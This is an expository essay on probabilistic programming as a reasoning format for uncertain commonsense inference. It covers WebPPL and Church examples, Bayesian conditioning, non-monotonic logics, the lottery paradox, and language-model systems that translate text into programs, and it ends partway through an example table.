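# Probabilistic Programs as a Reasoning Format for Uncertain Commonsense Inference

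## Probabilistic programs and how they answer a question

A probabilistic program is a program that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over situations. Statisticians write such programs to analyse data, and cognitive scientists write them to model how people draw conclusions from limited evidence. The programmer describes how a situation might come about and adds any observations. Separate software, called the inference engine, then works out how probable each possible situation is, given those observations.

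For most of the field's history, human experts wrote the programs. Language models can now write them too. In the system behind *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), a language model writes a new program for each question asked in ordinary language, and Bayesian inference computes the answer. The more familiar alternative is direct judgment, where the language model outputs an answer or a probability without running a program. To compare the two, it helps to see what a probabilistic program does when it runs, and a very small one can show most of this.

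### Random choices, conditions and queries

Probabilistic programs are built from random choices. In WebPPL, a small probabilistic language that runs in a web browser, the expression `flip(0.2)` returns true with probability 0.2 and false otherwise, drawing again each time it is evaluated. The web textbook chapter *Models, simulation, and degrees of belief* uses two such flips in a toy medical model. A patient has lung cancer with probability 0.01 and, independently, a cold with probability 0.2, and coughs if either is present. This is a generative model because it runs from causes to effects, producing one complete imaginary patient per run. Over many runs, about 21% of the imaginary patients cough (1 − 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.208).

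A doctor usually has the opposite problem, since she can see the cough but not its cause. To reason backwards, the program needs two more parts. A condition is a statement that keeps only the simulated situations that agree with an observation, here that the patient coughs. A query is the expression whose probability or distribution the program has to compute, here whether the patient has lung cancer. Out of 1,000 simulated patients, about 208 cough, and 10 of those have cancer, so the answer is 10/208, or a little under 5%. Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, treat conditioning as the defining feature of a probabilistic language. Almost every programming language can produce random numbers, but ordinary languages lack a way to write a condition and an engine that carries it out.

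The probability of a hypothesis before conditioning is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and its odds form is the easiest to use by hand. Odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

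In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under H than under its rival. In the toy model, a patient with lung cancer always coughs and a patient without it coughs 20% of the time, so the ratio is 5. Prior odds of 1 to 99 therefore become 5 to 99, which is a probability of 5/(5 + 99), or 0.048, the same answer as before.

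Under this rule, the answer also depends heavily on the prior. An exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) concerns Marfan syndrome, which affects about 1 person in 15,000. Certain eye features are ten times as common in people with the syndrome (0.7) as in people without it (0.07). Someone with such a feature still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the syndrome.

### Kay loses a match

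Suppose a player, Kay, is strong with probability 0.5. In any given match, Kay is slack, meaning not really trying, with probability 0.2. Kay wins with probability 0.9 if strong and trying, 0.3 if strong and slack, 0.3 if weak and trying, and 0.1 if weak and slack. If Kay loses a match, how probable is it that Kay is strong?

In WebPPL the whole problem takes ten lines:

```
var kay = function() {
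  var strong = flip(0.5)
  var slack = flip(0.2)
  var pWin = strong ? (slack ? 0.3 : 0.9)
                    : (slack ? 0.1 : 0.3)
  var wins = flip(pWin)
  condition(!wins)
  return strong
}
Infer({method: 'enumerate', model: kay})
```

The notation `a ? b : c` means "b if a is true, otherwise c", and the exclamation mark means "not". The first six lines are the generative model. The `condition` line throws out every situation in which Kay wins, and the `return` line is the query. `Infer` is the call to the inference engine, and `'enumerate'` has it go through every possible combination of the three flips, of which there are eight. Four of the eight end in a loss:

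| Kay is | Prior probability | Chance of losing | Probability of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| strong, trying | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| strong, slack | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| weak, trying | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| weak, slack | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

A strong Kay loses with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. A weak Kay loses with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74. The prior odds are even, so the posterior odds that Kay is strong are 22 to 74. One loss therefore lowers the probability that Kay is strong from 0.5 to 22/96, or about 0.23.

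The same model can answer other questions without any change to the description of Kay. Changing `return strong` to `return slack` makes the engine compute the probability that Kay wasn't trying, which the loss raises from 0.2 to 0.33 (0.16 out of 0.48). A large part of the format's appeal is that people can use one description of a situation to answer many questions and get answers that are consistent with each other.

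The six numbers in the program are assumptions made for the example, not measurements. Given those numbers, 0.23 follows by arithmetic, so anyone who accepts the program has to accept the result.

### The same answer by guessing and checking

Enumeration is one way to run the program. Rejection sampling is cruder and makes it easier to see what conditioning means. It goes like this:

1. Flip for strength. Suppose Kay comes out strong.
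2. Flip for slackness. Suppose Kay is trying, so the chance of winning is 0.9.
3. Flip for the match with that chance. Suppose Kay wins.
4. Check the condition. The real Kay lost, so discard this run and start again.
5. Suppose the next run gives a weak Kay who tries and loses. It agrees with the observation, so keep it and write down "not strong".
6. Carry on until there are enough kept runs, then report the share of them in which Kay is strong.

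Of 1,000 runs, about 480 should end in a loss, with Kay strong in 110 of them and weak in 370. The other 520 are discarded. The share of losses in which Kay is strong is 110/480, again about 0.23.

An actual batch of runs will differ slightly from these counts. *Methods*, in WebPPL's documentation, gives 100 kept runs as the default for rejection sampling. With so few, the standard error is about 0.04, so an answer of 0.19 or 0.27 would not be unusual. With ten thousand kept runs, the error falls to about 0.004. An engine that samples therefore returns an estimate, and its second decimal place may be unreliable.

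Throwing away the runs where B is false gives the right probability of A given B, which is defined as P(A and B) / P(B). The web textbook chapter *Conditioning* points out that rejection sampling computes this ratio by dividing the number of runs where both A and B hold by the number where B holds.

### Why use a whole programming language

For one match, a program is arguably overkill. A table of three yes-or-no variables and the probabilities linking them would be enough. Statisticians call this structure a Bayes net, which is a fixed list of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. There is a case for using a programming language once there is a second match or a second player.

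*Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2008) made this case with a language of the same name. Church extends Lisp, a family of languages in which programs consist of nested functions. Running an ordinary expression in Church draws a sample, and a procedure named `query` draws a sample subject to a condition. The designers could define `query` in a few lines of Church, as the guess-and-check loop above. WebPPL is a later, similar language that uses JavaScript syntax.

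Functions let one piece of knowledge cover any number of people. Instead of a variable for Kay's strength, the author writes a function that takes a person and returns a strength. There is an obvious snag. A function that flips a coin flips it again at every call, so Kay might be strong in the first match and weak in the second. Church and WebPPL solve this with memoisation, an operator named `mem` that stores the result of the first call and returns it on every later call with the same arguments:

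```
var strong = mem(function(person) { return flip(0.5) })
var slack = mem(function(person, match) { return flip(0.2) })
```

`strong('kay')` now has one value throughout a simulated world, while `slack('kay', 'match-1')` and `slack('kay', 'match-2')` are separate draws. Memoisation only saves time in ordinary programming, but here it changes what the program means, because two calls to a memoised flip always agree, while two plain fair flips agree half the time.

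Memoisation changes the answer if Kay loses twice. With memoised strength, both losses are evidence about the same value, so the likelihood ratio of 22 to 74 applies twice and the probability that Kay is strong falls to about 0.08. If the program drew strength afresh for each match, the second loss would give no information about Kay's strength in the first, and the probability that Kay was strong in the first match would stay at 0.23. A reader who skims the code could easily miss a forgotten `mem`, and the program would still run without an error.

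Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, work through a richer version about tug-of-war. Each person's strength is drawn from a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. In any match, each person has a 0.1 probability of being lazy and pulling at half strength, and the team with the larger total pull wins. If Bob and Mary beat Sue and Bill, Bob's expected strength rises from 10 to about 11. If Bob and two teammates beat a team of six, it rises to about 13. Switching between these cases only requires changing the names in one condition. Conditions can also be compound, for instance that Bob's team won and that Jane is more than twice as strong as Mary. A Bayes net would need a variable for each of these people and comparisons in advance. Goodman et al. compare a Church program to a specification from which one can build infinitely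 many Bayes nets.

The number of random choices can be random too. A program may first draw how many people turned up and then draw a strength for each. Van de Meent and colleagues regard the most important distinction between probabilistic languages as whether every program reduces to a finite list of random variables. In Church and WebPPL, among others, it need not. Such languages are universal, meaning that they can express any probability distribution a computer can calculate.

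Universality concerns what someone could write as a program. It doesn't help them choose what to write or estimate how long the answer will take to compute.

### What inference costs, and the common tools

Inference can take considerable time. Goodman and colleagues conceded that Church's flexibility made inference much harder, and that their first implementation was too slow for typical machine-learning work. Rejection sampling is slow when the observation is rare. *Prologue*, a web textbook chapter on inference algorithms, gives the example of three flips, conditioned on at least two coming out true. If each flip has a probability of 0.1 of being true, about 1 run in 36 meets the condition. At 0.01, only about 1 in 3,400 does, and the method becomes impractical even though the program is only a few lines long. Rare observations don't slow enumeration, but its work doubles with each additional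 yes-or-no choice, and it cannot handle a continuous quantity like Bob's strength.

The usual alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through possible runs of the program that, given enough steps, visits each run in proportion to its posterior probability. MCMC is approximate and can fail without an error message. In one example in *Prologue*, ten random numbers between 0 and 1 must add up to almost exactly 5. Countless combinations do, but the standard algorithm accepts only 1 or 2% of its proposed moves and returns samples that are nearly all alike.

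Stan, PyMC and Pyro are all more common than WebPPL in practical data analysis. *Stan*, by Carpenter, Gelman and colleagues, describes a language for statistical models that handles continuous unknowns by MCMC, but a modeller would have to sum over a discrete unknown, such as Kay's yes-or-no strength, by hand. PyMC is an open-source Python library for building Bayesian models and fitting them, mainly by MCMC, and *PyMC* (2023) documents its current design. *Pyro*, by Bingham, Chen and colleagues (2018), describes a universal language inside Python that relies mostly on variational inference, which searches for a simpler distribution close to the posterior and so works on large datasets.

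None of this matters much for a program as small as Kay's, because enumeration gives the exact answer at once. But whether 0.23 is a sensible belief about Kay depends on the program's assumptions. The program treats strength as all or nothing, makes slackness independent of strength, and gives a strong player who slacks the same chance as a weak one who tries. When a language model writes the program, these assumptions and the numbers mostly come from the model.

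Does the format fit everyday reasoning, in which people hold conclusions with varying confidence and withdraw them when they learn more? And what could an overseer (a person or system that has to judge whether to rely on a model's reasoning) check in such a program?

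## Graded and defeasible inference in logic and in probability

Someone who hears that Kay lost a match may suspect that Kay isn't a very good player, and may drop the suspicion on hearing that Kay had the flu. This inference is graded because the person holds the conclusion to a degree, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. It is also defeasible because it is reasonable given what the person knows, but they may have to withdraw it when they learn more. Classical deductive logic, the logic of mathematical proof, allows neither feature. That is the usual argument for using probability, and therefore probabilistic programs, in everyday reasoning. The argument works well against classical logic, but less well against the logics that philosophers and computer scientists built for defeasible inference.

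### Why deduced conclusions are permanent

In classical logic, premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible situation in which all the premises are true. Extra premises can only shrink the set of situations. A conclusion that holds throughout the larger set therefore holds throughout the smaller one. Logicians call this property monotony. With Γ and Δ for sets of premises and ⊨ for entailment:

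If Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ φ.

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never invalidate an earlier conclusion. This suits mathematics, where a proved theorem doesn't need rechecking each time someone proves another. It works less well for commonsense generalizations such as "all birds fly". From that premise and "Tweety is a bird", it follows that Tweety flies. If the reasoner then learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, it still follows that Tweety flies, but it now also follows that Tweety doesn't. These conclusions contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

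The definition does not allow for degrees of entailment either. Kay is strong in two of the four situations in which Kay loses and weak in the other two, so "Kay lost" entails nothing about Kay's strength. This holds even though the two situations in which Kay is weak have a total probability of 0.37 and the other two only 0.11.

Monotonicity also causes trouble within single conditional sentences. In *The Logic of Conditionals*, Adams (1965) supposes that Smith will retire if Brown wins an election. On the classical treatment of "if", it follows that Smith will retire if Brown wins and Smith dies beforehand. Few people who accept the premise would draw that conclusion.

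### The argument for probability, and Kay's excuse

The argument for probability has four premises:

1. People hold everyday conclusions to a degree.
2. New information can defeat those conclusions.
3. Classical consequence allows neither degrees nor defeat.
4. Conditioning a probability distribution allows both.

If all four are true, probability is a better format than deduction for everyday inference. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg make a similar argument in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*.

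Kay's case illustrates the claim about conditioning. After the loss, the probability that Kay is strong is 0.23. Suppose a spectator reports that Kay was slack. Adding the line `condition(slack)` to the program leaves only two of the four losing situations, in which Kay is either strong and slack (0.07) or weak and slack (0.09). The probability that Kay is strong rises to 0.07/0.16, or 0.44. If the spectator had instead reported that Kay was trying, it would have fallen to 0.04/0.32, or about 0.13.

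Statisticians call the rise from 0.23 to 0.44 explaining away. Weakness and slackness are rival explanations of the loss, so evidence for slackness makes weakness less likely. The report of slackness affects the probability of strength only because Kay lost. The program draws strength and slackness independently, so learning before the match that Kay was going to be slack would have left that probability at 0.5. After the loss and the report, it is still below 0.5, at 0.44, because even a slack Kay loses slightly less often if strong.

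If the spectator says nothing and Kay wins the next match, the odds that Kay is strong rise from 22:74 to 66:74, because a win is three times as probable for a strong Kay as for a weak one (0.78 against 0.26). That is a probability of 0.47, which is close to 0.44, but the win works differently because it is itself evidence of strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater, like Kay's win, is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater, like Kay's slackness, is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. A probabilistic program treats both as conditions and needs no separate rule for either. The difference between them appears in the program's structure but not in its answer.

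### Do the premises hold?

The ProbCOPA dataset records graded judgments about everyday inferences. Few people would deny that confidence comes in degrees, but it is less obvious that those degrees are probabilities. Someone may believe that rain is more likely than snow without believing that it is 3.5 times as likely, and a ranking would be enough to represent that belief.

There is good evidence that people withdraw conclusions. In Ruth Byrne's 1989 suppression task, people stop drawing a classically valid conclusion once they hear of a further condition that might not hold. Psychologists long considered this poor reasoning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001, revised 2024) reports a more recent view that classical logic was the wrong standard for the test.

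A defender of classical logic could correct the mistake about Tweety by replacing the false premise "All birds fly" with one that lists the exceptions, but the list would be impractically long and would have to include exceptions that nobody has yet met or imagined. The entry on defeasible reasoning makes the same point about scientific laws. Entailment also does not determine which premise to drop when several together produce a contradiction.

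Conditioning allows inference to be both graded and defeasible, but with limits. If a probabilistic program gives a statement probability 1, no observation that is possible in the program can lower it, just as a proved statement stays proved when premises are added. A condition can also refer only to what the program contains. Kay's program has no variable for illness, so it must be rewritten before anyone can condition on the flu.

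Probability theory is ordinary mathematics and therefore monotonic. When the spectator speaks and the probability that Kay is strong rises from 0.23 to 0.44, it remains true that the probability of strength given a loss is 0.23. The spectator's remark changes which conditional probability the reasoner should use, and the usual advice is to condition on everything one knows. This advice is not part of the mathematics, and no inference engine can enforce it. If the writer of a program leaves out a known fact, the engine correctly computes a conditional probability, but not the one the reasoner should use.

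### Logics that allow withdrawal

The premise is true, but it applies only to classical consequence. In the late 1970s, researchers began to build non-monotonic logics, in which a conclusion may no longer follow once a premise is added. One motive was the frame problem, the difficulty of inferring which things an event leaves unchanged.

Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) adds rules with exceptions. A default has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion, written (prerequisite : justification) / conclusion. The rule for birds is

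(bird : flies) / flies

If Tweety is a bird, and nothing the reasoner believes rules out that Tweety flies, the reasoner may conclude that Tweety flies. An extension is a stable set of beliefs that a reasoner can reach by applying defaults in this way. It goes like this for Tweety:

1. The reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird. The default applies, and the single extension contains "Tweety flies".
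2. The reasoner learns that Tweety is a penguin. All penguins are birds, so the bird default is still a candidate. A second default, (penguin : doesn't fly) / doesn't fly, is now a candidate too.
3. Applying either default blocks the other. There are two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which Tweety doesn't.

A skeptical reasoner, who believes only what is in every extension, withdraws "Tweety flies" but doesn't conclude "Tweety doesn't fly". Drawing that conclusion requires a priority among defaults, which John Horty's later version of the logic includes. The priority usually follows the specificity principle, by which a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds.

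Preferential logics start from a ranking of situations by how normal they are. "A normally implies B", written A |~ B, holds if B is true in all the most normal situations in which A is true. In the most normal situations with a bird, the bird isn't a penguin and flies. The most normal situations with a penguin rank lower, and the penguin in them doesn't fly. An order is enough here, with no numbers. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, studied these relations, which are exactly those that obey a short list of rules now known as System P. Three of them do most of the work:

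- Cautious Monotony: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then (A and B) |~ C.
- Cut: if A |~ B and (A and B) |~ C, then A |~ C.
- Or: if A |~ C and B |~ C, then (A or B) |~ C.

The rules keep only a weak form of monotony, called Cautious Monotony, under which learning something already expected never requires giving up a conclusion, though learning something unexpected may. The rules also imply that anyone who accepts B and C separately on the basis of A can accept them together.

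Defeasible argumentation works with arguments that attack one another. In Phan Minh Dung's version (1995), a set of arguments is admissible if none of them attacks another and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks one of its members. "The light is red" defeats "It looks red, so it is red" by undercutting the inference, without showing that the object is another colour. "Kay was slack" undercuts "Kay lost, so Kay is weak" in the same way.

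These logics can therefore withdraw a conclusion without probability, but they mostly lack degrees of belief. After the spectator's statement, an argumentation system drops "Kay is weak" and concludes nothing more about Kay's strength, while the program still gives weakness a probability of 0.56. That probability would be useful to someone betting on Kay's next match, but someone following a story about Kay might not need it and could do without the six invented numbers (numbers without data or a stated source) behind it. Inference in these logics is also computationally demanding, and for default logic with full quantifiers, no general procedure can confirm every conclusion that follows.

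### The same examples in numbers

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 birds are penguins, that no penguin flies, and that 940 of the other 990 birds fly. The probability that Tweety flies is 0.94 given only that Tweety is a bird. Conditioning on "penguin" leaves ten birds, none of which fly, so the probability drops to 0. This requires no priority rule, because every penguin is a bird and conditioning on both facts is therefore the same as conditioning on "penguin" alone.

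This convenience disappears when neither group contains the other. In a standard example, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are usually pacifists while Republicans usually aren't. Suppose the shares of pacifists are 90% and 10%. These figures alone say almost nothing about Republican Quakers, who may be a small and unusual group. A programmer has to add an assumption, and the common one is that the two memberships are independent among pacifists and also among non-pacifists. The odds that Nixon is a pacifist are then the Quaker odds times the Republican odds, divided by the odds in the whole population:

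(9 × 1/9) / population odds

If half the population are pacifists, the answer is 0.5. If only a fifth are, the population odds are 1 to 4 and the answer rises to 0.8, because Republicans are then only somewhat less pacifist than everyone else while Quakers are far more so. A skeptical default reasoner reaches no conclusion about Nixon. That is arguably the better response for someone who doesn't have the population figures, because the program returns a precise number whether or not the user knows them.

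In some preferential systems, an exceptional bird such as a penguin loses all the typical properties of birds, including wings. Logicians call this the drowning problem. Probability alone doesn't settle whether penguins have wings, because a high share of birds can have wings even if ten penguins have none. In a probabilistic program, penguins keep their wings if the author makes having wings depend only on being a bird. Logic and probabilistic programs both require a judgment about which properties go together.

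### The lottery, and how near to certain is enough

The simplest way to turn probabilities into plain beliefs is to accept whatever is probable enough, but even a small example can break this method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one with proportions that fit a group of twelve vegans. Nine are environmentalists, six of those nine avoid palm oil, and the three non-environmentalists don't. With a threshold of just over one half, we accept that vegans are usually environmentalists and that vegan environmentalists usually avoid palm oil. The Cut rule would then let us infer that vegans usually avoid palm oil, but only half of them do, which is below the threshold, so the rule fails.

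A higher threshold leads to the lottery paradox. If exactly one of 1,000 tickets wins, each ticket loses with probability 0.999, so a person with a threshold of 0.99 accepts of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that every ticket loses, but the person also knows that one wins. A large enough lottery creates the same problem for any threshold below 1. Some philosophers have tried to save the threshold rule by listing formal circumstances in which high probability isn't enough for acceptance. *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (Douven and Williamson, 2006) argues that a broad class of these repairs is trivial, because they only permit accepting what has probability 1.

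The Bayesian reply is to keep the probabilities and not accept any uncertain statement as true. A program for the lottery returns 0.999 for "ticket 1 loses" and 0 for "all the tickets lose", with no contradiction. This seems right, but the paradox returns if a larger system built from such programs rounds each answer to yes or no and passes it on as a condition. After conditioning on 999 tickets losing, the last ticket has probability 1 of winning. The system should pass on the probabilities instead, and whoever has to act should set the cut-off according to how bad a mistake would be.

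Adams connects logic and probability by comparing the assertion of "if A, then B" to a bet that is called off if A is false. If A is true, the bet wins when B is true and loses when B is false. Asserting the conditional is justified when the bet is much more likely to win than to lose, meaning that the probability of B given A is high. It isn't enough that the bet will probably not lose, because that is also true of a bet that will almost certainly be called off. The bet on Smith's retirement is good given that Brown wins but hopeless given that Smith is dead, so the bad inference fails, as it should. Adams adds that classical logic is safe when the premises are certain, which would explain why such fallacies are hard to find in mathematics.

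Adams and, later, Judea Pearl developed this into a probabilistic reading of System P, in which A |~ B means that the probability of B given A is as close to 1 as one likes. For Cut, suppose each premise falls short of 1 by at most ε. Then

P(C | A) ≥ P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) ≥ (1 − ε)² ≥ 1 − 2ε

Two premises with probability 0.99 therefore guarantee a conclusion with probability at least 0.98. Joining statements with "and" adds up the shortfalls in the same way. In the lottery, a thousand shortfalls of 0.001 add up to 1, which leaves no guarantee. System P is therefore a limiting case of probability, and using it without numbers is reasonably safe for short arguments from nearly certain premises, but Kay's program has no such premises.

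In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) handles lottery cases with a revised theory of how arguments defeat one another. He developed it because he thought existing theories, including default logic and his own earlier one, gave wrong answers in some cases.

### Ducks, urns and human error

Linguists call sentences like "ducks lay eggs" generics. This one is true, while "ducks are female" isn't, and no threshold on the proportion of ducks can separate the two correctly. Only adult females, a minority of ducks, lay eggs, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. Any threshold low enough to make the first sentence true would also make the second true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a more extreme case from Nicholas Asher and Francis Jeffry Pelletier: "birds fly" could stay true even if a freak accident left every surviving bird flightless.

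A Bayesian can reply that a generic doesn't report a percentage. It may make a comparison, since ducks lay eggs far more often than animals in general do but are female about as often as other animals. It may also describe how ducks come about rather than how many there are now, in which case the freak accident is one more variable in the program. Both replies are plausible, but the programmer has to build the chosen reading into the program. Translating "ducks lay eggs" as `flip(0.9)` produces a program in which nine out of ten drakes lay eggs. The sentence is easier to express in default logic, because a default contains no percentage to get wrong.

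Another objection is that a single probability can't distinguish ignorance from known risk. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 0.5 for the first urn and, by symmetry, 0.5 for the second. Many people still prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability fits this preference, because the probabilities of red and black in the second urn would both have to be below 0.5, yet they must sum to 1.

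The Bayesian reply is that the two urns need different programs. The program for the second urn first draws the proportion of red balls, say with all proportions equally likely, and then draws a ball. If the first ball is red and is put back, the probability that the next is red rises to 2/3, and after ten reds in a row it is 11/12. For the first urn it stays at 0.5. So the programs represent the difference, but it shows only if somebody queries the proportion as well as the next ball. Treating all proportions as equally likely is also an invented assumption about something nobody knows.

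Some researchers would use a range instead. Angelo Gilio's version of System P gives each conditional a lower and an upper probability, and the range between them widens as inferences accumulate. For instance, if two statements each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is between 0.8 and 0.9. Giving a range is arguably more honest where there is no data, though the small programs considered here return a single distribution.

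People also break the rules of probability. In an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people rate it more likely that Linda, a former student activist, is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. A probabilistic program can't produce this answer, because every run in which she is a feminist bank teller is also a run in which she is a bank teller. Some Bayesians reply that people estimate probabilities by imagining a few situations, which gives noisy results. This explains random variation in people's answers better than it explains an error that most people make in the same direction. Others reply that the program is a standard for good reasoning, not a description of people. That is a fair answer, but anyone who gives it can no longer measure the program's success by how closely it matches human judgments.

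Some of the evidence does fit probability theory. Pfeifer and Kleiter (2005), in *Coherence and Nonmonotonicity in Human Reasoning*, ran four experiments on rules of System P and found relatively good agreement between people's inferences and the upper and lower bounds that probability theory allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most other studies also support the rules of System P, but the findings on specificity conflict. One study found that people take specificity into account, and another found that they don't. None of this favours probability over the non-monotonic logics, because System P belongs to both.

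### How well hand-written programs predict people

A sharper test needs judgments that vary in degree. Gerstenberg and Goodman (2012), in *Ping Pong in Church*, took the tug-of-war functions described earlier and presented the contest as ping-pong. Thirty people recruited online each saw 20 tournaments of three matches, eight with single players and twelve with teams of two. After each tournament they rated player A's strength on a slider from "very weak" to "very strong". Half the tournaments were mirror images of the other half, with the results reversed. These are the single-player patterns in which A won, with the extra information from a second experiment:

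| Pattern | Results | Later information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded | A beats B three times | B was lazy in match 2 |
| Strong indirect | A beats B; B beats C and D | B was lazy in match 1 |
| Weak indirect | A beats B; B loses to C and D | B was lazy in match 1 |
| Diverse | A beats B, C and D | C was lazy in match 2 |

The program's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.98, and the median correlation with a single person's ratings was 0.92. People rated A highest after wins against three different opponents and lowest when the only opponent A beat went on to lose twice. The program rated A slightly higher on strong indirect evidence than on confounded evidence, but this prediction failed. People's ratings for the two patterns didn't differ significantly, and only 16 of the 30 participants showed the predicted difference. Gerstenberg and Goodman note that the program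 would fit these ratings better with a higher chance of laziness.

The second experiment tested explaining away. Twenty new participants rated A's strength, then learned from an always truthful commentator that one player had been lazy in one match, and rated A again. If B was lazy when A won, the win is weaker evidence that A is strong, just as Kay's slackness made the loss weaker evidence that Kay is weak. Ratings fell a lot for strong indirect evidence, where the conclusion about A depends on one match, and barely moved for confounded evidence, where A had beaten B three times. Ratings didn't fall when the commentator's information had nothing to do with A, so people weren't just drifting towards the middle of the scale. The correlation between the ratings and the program's predictions was 0.97, and the median correlation for individual participants was 0.86.

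These fits are impressive for a single program that nobody adjusted between patterns, but they support only limited conclusions. The instructions included the program's main assumptions, among them the 10% chance of underperforming, so the experiments tested how people reason within a given model, not whether they would have come up with it. The researchers put ratings and predictions on a common scale before comparing them, so the fit measures agreement in the pattern of the ratings, not their size. They also reported no rival model, such as a weighted count of wins, that might have done nearly as well. People rated A's strength, not their confidence in that judgment. Goodman and colleagues mention in their later chapter that they already know of questions on which people and the program begin to diverge.

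### Keeping the logic solver and sampling the premises

Some recent systems keep deductive logic and put the uncertainty into the premises. A language model translates the problem into logic, and a solver, a program that checks what follows, does the deduction. The deduction often stalls because the text leaves out something obvious, such as that rabbits are animals. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGOS, a system in which the language model proposes missing rules and scores each one twice, for whether it is common sense and for whether it is relevant. ARGOS assumes that everyone agrees on a single body of common sense.

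Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, drop that assumption. Should a guest bring a present to a birthday party if the invitation doesn't mention presents? Sensible people disagree, and each can give a valid argument from his or her own beliefs. The paper defines the abductive probability of a statement c, given premises S, as the share of people whose beliefs L, added to S, entail c:

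AP(S, c) = average over people of [1 if S and L entail c, otherwise 0]

Nobody can look up everyone's beliefs, so an algorithm called PACS samples them from a language model:

1. The language model translates the text into premises and a query, and the solver finds that the premises don't settle the query.
2. The language model proposes several commonsense statements, each in English and then in logic.
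3. PACS scores each proposal by how much it leaves open, counting the remaining combinations of truth values and the variables not yet fixed. It keeps the few proposals that leave the least open and builds on those.
4. Whenever a line of reasoning reaches a final answer, PACS stores it as one imaginary person's view.
5. When time runs out, the majority of the stored answers decides between true and false.

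The researchers tested PACS on four sets of true-or-false questions. In the set based on FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles, annotators had created gaps by rewording part of a problem, for instance changing "professor" to "teacher". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with Llama 3 8B and then with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Chain of thought and self-consistency are both forms of direct judgment. In chain of thought, the model reasons in writing before it answers. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over 20 such chains.

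| Method | FOLIO | CosmosQA | QUAIL | Disamb-QA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 68 / 73 | 75 / 88 | 66 / 72 | 74 / 89 |
| Self-consistency | 71 / 77 | 80 / 90 | 70 / 75 | 81 / 92 |
| ARGOS | 78 / 80 | 82 / 90 | 73 / 80 | 80 / 83 |
| PACS | 82 / 88 | 82 / 91 | 80 / 84 | 88 / 93 |

PACS clearly beats direct judgment on FOLIO and QUAIL. With the larger model, it beats self-consistency by only one point on the other two datasets. Cotnareanu and colleagues attribute the weak result on CosmosQA partly to simpler questions and partly to errors in translating English into logic. On FOLIO, PACS with the 70B model scored 88%, compared with 82% for self-consistency with GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model from August 2025. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the margins may not hold for newer models.

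The scores also don't test the probabilities, because PACS turns its estimate into true or false before scoring. The researchers didn't compare the estimated shares with a survey of real people. The stored answers come from a search that favours quick resolutions, so their proportions needn't match those in any population.

Even a perfect estimate would measure something different from what Kay's program computes. An abductive probability of 0.9 that Kay is weak would mean that nine people in ten hold beliefs that entail this conclusion. It could not represent a single person who is 77% sure. Withdrawing a conclusion also works differently. Each imaginary person reasons classically, so by monotony, no new premise can remove a conclusion while that person's beliefs stay fixed. PACS changes its answer when the text adds that Tweety is a penguin because the language model generates different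 beliefs from the longer text.

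## How a language model turns a situation into a program

In a program pipeline, a language model writes the program and an inference engine runs it. The language model's task is either translation or model synthesis. In translation, a person has already programmed the situation, and the language model only turns new sentences into statements that fit the program. Given the ten-line program about Kay, it would turn "Kay lost" into `condition(!wins)`. In model synthesis, the language model writes the rest of the program as well. It has to work out that strength and slackness matter, decide whether one depends on the other, and specify how they affect the chance of winning.

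Success at translation is weak evidence of success at model synthesis. In translation, someone else has already chosen the variables, and choosing them is arguably harder than interpreting each sentence correctly.

### Translating sentences into an existing model

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework called rational meaning construction, in which understanding a sentence means translating it into code for a probabilistic model of the world. Statements of fact become conditions that update the model, and questions become queries to it. The demonstrations use Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training on source code, and programs written in Church.

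For each new sentence, Codex receives a prompt with three parts:

1. the full text of the Church model;
2. a handful of example translations, each pairing an English sentence with its Church code;
3. the new sentence, which the user has marked as a condition or a query.

Codex continues the text, and the natural continuation is a line of Church. These are three of the examples in the prompt about tug-of-war:

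| English | Church |
| --- | --- |
| Alice won against Bob. | `(condition (won-against '(alice) '(bob)))` |
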